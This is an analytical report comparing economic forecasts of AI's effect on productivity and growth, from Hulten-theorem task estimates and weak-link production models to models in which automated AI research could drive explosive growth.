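Most economists who estimate AI's effect on growth start with the tasks people do at work rather than extending a historical curve. They estimate how many of those tasks AI will make cheaper and by how much, then add up the savings.

### Hulten's theorem

The adding up relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by

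TFP gain ≈ the task's share of total spending × the percentage saving on it

If bookkeeping takes up 2 percent of all spending and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.6 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.6 percent. For a given saving, TFP rises by the same amount whether the software helps bookkeepers or replaces them.

The theorem assumes efficient markets and is accurate only for small changes, because a large saving also changes the spending shares. If companies want little extra bookkeeping when it gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, and a second 30 percent saving is worth less than the first.

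### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to argue that AI will have only a modest effect on productivity. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula, which multiplies four inputs, and got an effect almost ten times as large. The figures for Acemoglu come from the 2024 working-paper version.

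| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | |

The share of tasks AI could affect accounts for about half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale). Acemoglu's figure comes from ratings of individual tasks, in which a task counts as exposed if a language model could make it much faster. Aghion and Bunel chose a study that rates the abilities a job requires, which gives a far higher number. That number is a share of tasks, not GDP, so they have to assume the two shares are similar.

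Their case is stronger on whether using AI pays. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at current prices, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. In the same study, the share rises within ten years to about 50 percent if computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they fall by 50 percent a year. Applying either estimate to AI in general assumes that computer vision is representative.

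The two savings figures come from overlapping sets of experiments. Acemoglu averaged the results of one experiment on analysts and one on customer service staff, and left out a third because its programming task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included the programming experiment, which had the largest gain.

Combining Acemoglu's share of tasks with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives 0.23 points a year, three times the low estimate and a third of the high one. The disagreement about how much of the economy's work AI can affect therefore changes the estimate by about the same factor as the other two disagreements combined.

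Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many share inputs. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts and gives the assumptions behind 12. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and an IMF study of Europe both forecast 0.2 points a year or less, using the same 23 percent as Acemoglu. At the high end, the Bank for International Settlements assumes a productivity boost of 1.5 points a year, based partly on Goldman Sachs's forecast.

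Both calculations also cover only the production of goods and services, not research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because faster research could raise growth more than any saving on existing tasks. Aghion and Bunel agree that it could make their own estimate too low.

### Goldman Sachs and the units of productivity

Goldman Sachs's economists estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, with a range of 0.3 to 3.0 points. Labour productivity is output per worker (or per hour), so these figures aren't directly comparable with gains in TFP. When TFP rises, companies also invest more, which raises output per worker further. If capital eventually grows in step with output, output per worker rises by the TFP gain divided by (1 − α), where α is capital's weight. When α is one third,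 that is 1.5 times the TFP gain. The table uses this factor to convert every estimate and adds the result to the usual 1.9 percent growth in US output per person.

| Estimate | TFP, points a year | Output per worker, points a year | Doubling time if it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 37 years |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.1 | 35 years |
| Goldman Sachs, low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 32 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 1.0 | 24 years |
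| Goldman Sachs, median | 1.0 | 1.5 | 21 years |
| Goldman Sachs, high | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14 years |

The high estimate, a TFP gain of 20 percent in ten years, would require using AI for 88 percent of all tasks in the economy, given Aghion and Bunel's labour share and their 40 percent saving.

The estimates describe level effects, meaning that growth is faster only until output reaches a higher level, so none of the doubling times in the last column is a forecast. Aghion and Bunel say that the extra growth will end once the whole economy has adopted AI. Goldman Sachs estimates a boost that lasts ten years and begins only after adoption is widespread. According to Cunningham, Goldman's economists found that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology.

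The economist Jonathan Haskel gets a similar result without counting tasks, by extrapolating from how much companies invest in software, research and other intangible assets. His method gives up to 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

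*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds Hulten's theorem into a model of the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people's expectations of how powerful AI will be, but the authors attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and say that nobody can yet rule out any of them.

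Three inputs determine how much AI raises productivity:

- m, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by wages
- d, diffusion, the share of the time that people actually use AI for those tasks
- a, the gain per task, measured as a logarithm (0.45 means 57 percent more output per unit of cost)

A fourth, the automation share, is the fraction of AI's work that it does outright instead of helping a person.

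| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| m · d · a | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

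The product m · d · a is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although no single input is more than three times as large.

Because m is a share of wages, and wages make up 60 percent of income, the TFP gain is roughly 0.6 · m · d · a. That gives 0.007, 0.032 and, in the extreme scenario, 0.144. The approximation overstates this last gain because the tasks that AI makes cheap take up a shrinking share of spending.

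Among the older estimates, Acemoglu's inputs give a product of 0.012, the same as in the modest scenario, though he allows ten years for it. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 0.12, between the substantial and extreme scenarios. They also put the share of tasks AI could affect at 60 percent, close to Korinek and colleagues' ceiling of 62 percent, which covers all the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff.

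GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because AI also leads companies to invest. When AI takes over a task, its entire wage bill moves from labour to capital, even if the saving is small, and someone has to build the computers that do the work. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The growth formula for TFP, capital and labour from the start of this report splits the rise in GDP as follows, in hundredths of a logarithm:

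| Source of extra GDP | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| More capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Fewer people in work | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 8.0 | 29.1 |

The totals convert to 1.6%, 8.3% and 34%. The last is slightly above the model's 32.4% because the shares of capital and labour change too much for a simple average to be exact.

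More than half of the extra GDP therefore depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which Korinek and colleagues had to assume. In their main version, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. If capital were available without limit at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent higher. They lean towards a high value because companies can build data centers in a year or two, but the shortages of power and memory chips could easily make that value too optimistic.

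In the extreme scenario, almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. Unemployment rises to 11.9 percent.

The model leaves out catastrophes and financial crises, so the outcomes may be less safe than they look. It also leaves out advances in robotics and most of the feedback from AI-driven research to better AI, which could make its growth estimates too low. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues call the effects of research in their model "likely a lower bound".

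### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also said how much people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job.

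The GDP estimates come from running each person's answers through the model, not from direct forecasts of GDP. In the median estimate, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the estimates range from 3 to 19 percent higher.

That median depends on how the survey asked about capability. The typical respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the authors convert to 71 percent of knowledge work. But when knowledge workers estimated what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could, the median answer was only 27 percent. That figure would put m at 0.17, below even the modest scenario.

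### Fifteen percent growth without a doubling

Financial Express reported that in the extreme scenario annual growth reaches 15 percent, "with the economy doubling in size roughly every four and a half years". The arithmetic is right, since the paper measures growth in logarithms and ln 2 / 0.154 is 4.5 years. The paper says that incomes per person would double every five years if that growth rate were sustained, a condition the news report left out.

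The model stops at the start of 2030, when GDP is 49 percent higher than in 2024. The 15.4 percent growth rate is for a single year. Growth since 2024 averages less than 7 percent a year, a rate at which GDP doubles in about ten years.

The model's own curves would not keep growth at 15 percent either. Both m and d follow logistic curves, and in the extreme scenario both are past their steepest point by 2030, m since early 2028 and d since mid-2029. AI's share of all tasks (m · d) rises from 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later. After that it can double only once more before reaching its 62 percent ceiling. If we extend the curves past 2030, an extension that is not in the paper, the share reaches 42 percent in 2031, 51 percent in 2032 and 57 percent in 2033. AI's direct contribution to TFP growth peaks at 7.1 percentage points in the year to 2031 and falls to 3.3 points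 by the year to 2035.

Growth could still continue at 15 percent or more if robots took over physical work or AI sped up research enough, but the model doesn't include those mechanisms. Anyone who calculates a doubling time by dividing ln 2 by the last year's growth rate is assuming that such mechanisms exist.

### Why a longer time horizon has no fixed value in GDP

The model doesn't include METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubled every four months from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, that would be ten and a half doublings, or roughly a 1,400-fold rise. Such a rise is compatible with all three scenarios. On average, each doubling would correspond to about 0.1 percent more GDP in the modest scenario and about 2.5 percent more in the extreme one.

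One reason for the difference is that a longer horizon raises output only if people spend money on the tasks it adds. From records of how people use Claude, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI is already used for 22 percent of work in cognitive occupations and 1 percent of work in all others. An AI that can do a year-long software project still can't repair a roof. And once it can write routine emails, further doublings of its horizon don't add to the emails it can write. The value of a doubling depends on how much the economy spends on tasks whose length falls between the old horizon and the new one, which can differ from one doubling to the next.

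The time AI saves on a task depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a worker gives a task to an AI model, takes a fifth of the task's normal time to check the result, and redoes the work if it is wrong. If the AI's own cost is negligible, the share of time saved is the success rate minus 20 percentage points. On the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, the saving is about 60 percent for one-hour tasks, 30 percent for 12-hour tasks and 10 percent for 48-hour tasks. The 12-hour tasks are at the model's 50 percent horizon, so they save nothing if checking takes half as long as doing the work.

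Even a reliable model adds little to GDP until companies use it. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI. Korinek and colleagues set diffusion in mid-2026 at 10 percent, because firms that have adopted AI use it for few of their tasks. If AI could do all cognitive work tomorrow, with diffusion still at 10 percent and the extreme scenario's gain per task, m · d · a would be 0.624 × 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.05. That is slightly less than in the substantial scenario, so AI's capabilities could improve greatly with little immediate effect on output.

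Changing the assumed speed of adoption can change a forecast severalfold. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* considers slow, medium and fast adoption and estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan.

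Electricity shows why adoption can take decades. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories kept the layout of water mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. Productivity rose only after small electric motors let each machine run on its own, and owners could rearrange the factory around an assembly line. The gains arrived in the United States and Europe about thirty years after the invention.

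Aghion and Bunel infer from this thirty-year lag that AI should raise productivity within the next few years, since machine learning became prominent in the 1990s. If the lag started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 instead, the gains would arrive around 2052.

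## How tasks that machines cannot do limit growth

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small savings. If AI made a large group of tasks almost free, the effect on GDP would depend mostly on the tasks that stayed slow or costly, which economists call weak links. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) argues that a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output sharply. Jones used this to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest, and has since applied the idea to AI.

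### The production function

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine all the tasks in the economy with a formula that, for n tasks, looks like this:

Y = Z · (α₁·Y₁^ρ + … + αₙ·Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that people and machines do. The α's weight each task by its importance, and Z is productivity that affects every task equally.

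The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task gets 1 percent cheaper relative to another, companies use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is indispensable. If the amount of any task falls to zero, its term in the formula becomes infinite and output falls to zero. If the amount instead grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, and the remaining terms still limit output.

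At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = Z / (α₁/Y₁ + … + αₙ/Yₙ)

Tasks that machines cannot do limit growth in the same way that the slower stages of a journey limit its average speed. Even if one stage takes no time, the others take as long as before.

### What free tasks would add

Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all spending become free and unlimited, and the amount of every other task stays the same. Output then rises by the factor

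(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1/(1 − s). Software's share of US GDP, s, is about 2 percent, so free and unlimited software would raise the level of output by about 2 percent, without permanently raising its growth rate.

If tasks that account for 90 percent of spending became free, output would rise tenfold. If this happened over ten years, output would grow by 26 percent a year and double every three years, close to the 30 percent a year that counts as explosive growth. Growth can therefore be very fast for a time even if machines cannot do every task, provided that few such tasks are left. Growth from this source would stop after the ten years.

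| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 33% | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4-fold |
| 50% | +19% | +35% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 90% | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that all cognitive work accounts for a third of spending, or half of what the economy pays for labour. With their elasticity of 0.3, they calculate that making this work free would yield a gain of 18 percent (the formula gives 19). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from an essay by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. That result requires an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, GDP would double.

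All these figures assume that the people and machines that used to do the tasks that become free don't move to other work. If they all moved and were just as useful there, the remaining tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs, and output would also be multiplied by that factor. At an elasticity of 0.3, free cognitive work would then raise GDP by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. That is an upper limit, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, but over a few decades many people would change jobs or train for different ones. The small numbers in the table are therefore better estimates for the first few years than for the long run.

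In the same formula, losing software lowers output far more than adding software raises it. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would add 2 percent to output, but losing 90 percent of existing software would reduce output by 15 percent, and losing 99 percent would reduce it by two thirds. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. An AI that is superhuman at programming can't do most other work, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

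### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti first use their model to explain past growth. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Yᵢ = mᵢ·Kᵢ + hᵢ·Lᵢ

One machine does mᵢ units of task i and one person does hᵢ. Companies choose whichever is cheaper, so they automate a task when machines have improved enough relative to wages. At that moment both cost the same, and the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task much faster than people did. In growth rates:

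TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth of m − growth of h)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks plus everything else that raises productivity. Jones and Tonetti calculate it for US private business since 1950. Labour-augmenting productivity (output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income) grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to this growth by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. Each year machines took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did, which at an elasticity of 0.3 contributed 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points. That leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent a year. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

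They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Those tasks would have become the weak links. Spending on the automated tasks would have shrunk as they got cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth, with productivity rising about 12 percent in 73 years instead of 2.4-fold.

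This calculation leaves out that inventors would presumably have worked on other things if they couldn't automate new tasks. It also depends on how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti had an AI tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". For private business, the tool's estimates average 33 percent of tasks automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

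The 87 percent depends heavily on these two numbers. If the true share in 2023 were 64 percent, the automation rate would be half as high. In Jones and Tonetti's robustness check, machines would then have needed to improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the growth that the method can firmly attribute to automation would shrink to about 3 percent of the total. People can't easily tell whether a typical business had automated 64 or 81 percent of its tasks, and neither can a language model. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but repetition can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

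### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output, and the higher output pays for more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the same weak links hold it back.

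They run this feedback loop with two sets of numbers. One matches US private business since 1950, and the other makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. The results in Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, are:

| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
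| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | not in the main case | around 2060 |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been at the old growth rate, while in the faster one it is 2.4 times as high by 2040.

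That simulation starts in 2020, and apart from the rebound after the pandemic, US growth since then has been far below 4 percent. So 2060 is better read as about 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. If that happened in 2030, infinite income would arrive around 2070.

Version 0.4 says that its numbers may change, and Version 0.5 followed in May. In slides that Jones presented on 1 May, the computer-like case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", is already somewhat faster, with growth of 13 percent in 2040, while the slower case is almost unchanged.

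Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, the strength of the feedback loop. In the simplest version, output follows dy/dt = g·y^Φ, where g is the initial growth rate. This is the family of curves from the start of this subject, dy/dt = y^(1+e), with e equal to Φ − 1. Above 1, Φ leads to a singularity after

1 / ((Φ − 1) · g) years

For the computer-like economy, Φ is 2.06, which gives 23 years. The full model gives about 40 years, because people still have to do some of the tasks for most of that time. For the slower case, Φ is 0.95, so growth never explodes. It would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but so slowly that people alive today would notice little change.

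A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold of 1. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, which is based on the initial automation rate, raising that rate from 1.7 to 1.75 percent a year would be enough to bring Φ to 1. No list of tasks, whether compiled by a chatbot or by people, is precise enough to distinguish those two rates. The model is therefore of some use for projecting the next few decades of slow automation, but the odds that the slower case ends in an explosion are close to even.

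### The dispute over the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti have two kinds of evidence for a low elasticity. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues of how easily companies substitute machines for workers gives an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies give 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates already include the effect of companies automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

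Computers provide the other evidence. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. This fits an elasticity of substitution below 1, which implies that an input's share of income falls as the input becomes abundant.

The computer data can't show that the elasticity is as low as 0.3, though. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, then at 0.3 a tenfold rise in computing relative to output would have cut their share of income about 215-fold. Their share actually fell by less than a third. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain this only if computers kept taking over new tasks. That supports their account of how automation raises growth, but it also shows how quickly people find new uses for a machine as it gets cheaper.

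The authors have lowered the elasticity themselves. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5:

| | January slides | Version 0.4, March |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| GDP gain if a third of spending became free | 50% | 19% |
| Φ, main case | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Income in 2060 above its old trend, main case | 19% | 13% |

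(A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen.) With the change, the model no longer predicts eventual explosive growth. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, sums up a talk the two gave in February as predicting explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years, which is no longer the main result. But the forecast for 2060 hardly changed, because they refit the model to the same past growth each time. The elasticity greatly affects how much free tasks would add and what happens in the distant future, but it has much less effect on a forecast of the next few decades that assumes automation continues as before.

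Critics mostly attack that last assumption. The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects robots that can do general labour around 2030. On this view, data that end between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show what AI has changed, and the elasticity no longer matters once the weak links are not human labour.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, a scarce task limits output whether the shortage is of people or of electricity. The argument that tasks machines cannot do limit growth is stronger if it adds that investment can relieve a shortage of power plants but can't quickly produce more people. If robots could do every essential task, they could build whatever was still scarce, except land and raw materials.

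The blog's timetable would require much faster automation than in either simulation. To cut the share of tasks that people do from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2033, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, more than six times the rate in the computer-like case. The blog bases its timetable partly on METR's time horizons and claims that the same pattern will hold for physical work. METR's tasks are all done on a computer, so they provide little evidence for that claim.

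Jones replies to such forecasts with two examples. Driverless cars still aren't everywhere, more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. And in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Both examples involve AI built for one purpose, however, and the dispute is about whether general-purpose AI will spread in the same way.

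Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises objections that don't depend on when robots arrive. In the model, new ideas improve machines at the same percentage rate for every task, but the tasks that limit growth are the most profitable to work on, so companies should direct research at them. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input. That would make little difference by itself, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task they are good enough at. Digital workers would matter only if they were much better than other machines at the tasks people still do, which is again a claim about how fast automation will happen.

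Coey also points out that much of today's AI helps people with a task instead of replacing them, while the model has each task done entirely by people or entirely by machines. This objection is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection" to fit the low baseline in the data. If a few tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to this rate. If AI helped nurses and electricians improve by 2 percent a year instead, growth could never fall below about 2 percent.

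Companies can also reorganise their work so that they need less of whatever is scarce. Jones and Tonetti treat this as a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and a plough, and later a GPS-guided tractor. In their model, new procedures mean faster progress in mᵢ or hᵢ, and the elasticity stays the same. This is a reasonable way to describe the past, but the simulations assume that people will invent new procedures about as fast as they did in private business or in the computer industry, and AI might speed that up too.

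Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real economy to be a mix of both. I think the slower one is an extreme, since it assumes that AI doesn't change the pace of automation. But the model allows the whole economy to automate faster than the computer industry did, so the faster one isn't an upper limit.

### Ordinary growth until the last tasks

Weak links make it difficult to predict growth from past growth, even when automation proceeds at a perfectly steady pace. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that each year tasks worth another 2 percent of the original spending become free. Nothing else changes, and nobody moves to other work. After t years output is 1/(1 − 0.02·t) times its original size:

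| Year | Tasks that are free | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.25 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 50% | 2 | 4.2% |
| 40 | 80% | 5 | 11% |
| 45 | 90% | 10 | 25% |
| 48 | 96% | 25 | 100% |

Output follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite in year 50, when the last task becomes free. Yet in the first ten years the growth rate rises by only about half a percentage point, which recessions and booms would easily hide. An economist who extrapolated from those years would expect output in year 45 to be about 3 times its original size, but it would be 10 times.

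Now suppose that machines can never do the last 10 percent of the tasks. The table is the same up to year 45, and then growth stops. Someone who extrapolated the final year's growth rate of 20 percent would expect output to rise another sixfold in the next decade, but it wouldn't rise at all. Economists couldn't use data on past growth to distinguish these two economies, because the only difference is in tasks that nobody has automated yet.

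In their full model, Jones and Tonetti simulate three economies. Machines eventually do every task in the first, 3 percent of tasks always need people in the second, and the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero in the third. If the past pattern of automation continues, growth is indistinguishable across the three for about 75 years. It then explodes in the first economy and falls towards 0.5 percent in the second. Capital's share of income goes to 100 percent in the first and to zero in the second, where the people who do the remaining tasks earn almost all the income.

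## How AI research could speed up AI research

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines take over research at the same pace as all other work. AI companies may automate their own research much sooner, since a large part of it is programming, which current models do well. AI could then improve very quickly while most of the economy had barely changed.

The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines". He thought that what he called an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

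### When self-improvement speeds up

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI workers. The simplest equation for software that improves itself is

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−b). This is the family dy/dt = y^(1+e) again, with e = −b, so growth is faster than exponential only if b is negative. If b is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, even though the software keeps improving itself.

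The sign of b depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new improvements become harder to find. Good assumed that b is negative.

In other fields, improvements have clearly become harder to find. According to the summary in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that research effort had risen across a range of industries, products and firms, while each unit of effort achieved less. Progress in such a field can still speed up, but only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

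Write bS for how quickly software research gets harder. To keep S growing by g percent a year, research effort has to grow by bS × g percent a year. As long as people do all the research, better software doesn't provide that extra effort. AI workers are different, because their number rises in proportion to S. If AI does a share fS of the research, doubling S multiplies research effort by 2^fS, and the equation becomes

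dS/dt = S^(1 − bS + fS)

The b in the simple equation is therefore bS − fS. Growth can be faster than exponential even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as fS is larger than bS.

### The condition for the whole economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to the rest of the economy. They call growth "explosive" if it is faster than exponential, whatever its rate. Their model has three kinds of research, on software (S), hardware (H) and all other technology (A), and a sector that produces goods and services (Y).

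The number of AI workers, N, is the product of software efficiency, the computing power a dollar buys, and the amount invested in chips. Better software or better chips therefore provide more AI workers for every kind of research. Advances in other technology raise economic output, which pays for more chips.

Suppose that the number of people stays constant. Research effort on software then grows fS times as fast as N, and software improves at the rate at which the extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty:

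growth of S = fS/bS × growth of N

growth of H = fH/bH × growth of N

growth of Y = (fY + fA/((1 − a)·bA)) × growth of N

Here a is capital's weight in production and 1 − a is labour's. Dividing by 1 − a allows for the extra investment that follows a rise in productivity, as in the conversion from TFP to output per worker. If spending on chips grows in step with output, N grows at the sum of the three rates, so the feedback loop is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth when

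fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − a)·bA) > 1

At exactly 1, growth in the number of AI workers causes just enough progress to sustain itself. Above 1, it causes more than enough, so the growth rate keeps rising until the model reaches a singularity.

Davidson and colleagues set bS at 1, bH at 0.2, bA at 3.1 and labour's share at 0.6. These values give:

| Where AI does the work | Added to the sum by each 1% of tasks | Share of tasks needed |
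|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 0.050 | 20% |
| Software research only | 0.010 | 100% |
| Goods and services only | 0.010 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.005 | 186%, so impossible |
| All four equally | 0.075 | 13% |

Most of the sum for equal automation comes from hardware, because a bH of 0.2 means that the difficulty of improving chips has risen only slowly. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, starts from a similar figure, with chip technology doubling about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up only 60 percent of those inputs, which lowers the figure to about three and raises the thresholds to 33 percent for hardware research alone and 18 percent for equal automation. It then raises the estimate because better chips also allow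 more capable models, and lowers it because the easiest improvements are gone. Its final figure of about four gives thresholds of 25 and 15 percent.

In this form, the condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that people still do become bottlenecks, and a given share of automation contributes less and less as AI workers multiply. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite these bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. In that case, however, the level of automation in a single year isn't enough to tell whether growth will explode.

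### A singularity in six years

They calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The condition's four terms are then 0.05 for goods and services, 1 for software, 0.25 for hardware and 0.03 for other research, which add up to 1.33.

A version with only software and hardware shows why growth takes off. With fS and bS both equal to 1, the extra AI workers from better software exactly offset the extra difficulty of improving it further, so software's growth rate depends only on computing power. Suppose software at first triples every year, chips improve by 40 percent a year, and the number of chips never changes. Once chips are twice as good, software's growth rate doubles, so software grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Because AI workers do 5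 percent of chip research, having more of them also makes chips improve faster.

| Years | Quality of chips (start = 1) | Growth of software per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3-fold |
| 2.0 | 2 | 9-fold |
| 3.8 | 4 | 81-fold |
| 5.2 | 8 | 6,600-fold |
| 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

By the fourth row, software would be about 40 million times as efficient as at the start, so it might well have already reached a limit. The full simulation is faster than this version partly because higher output also pays for more chips.

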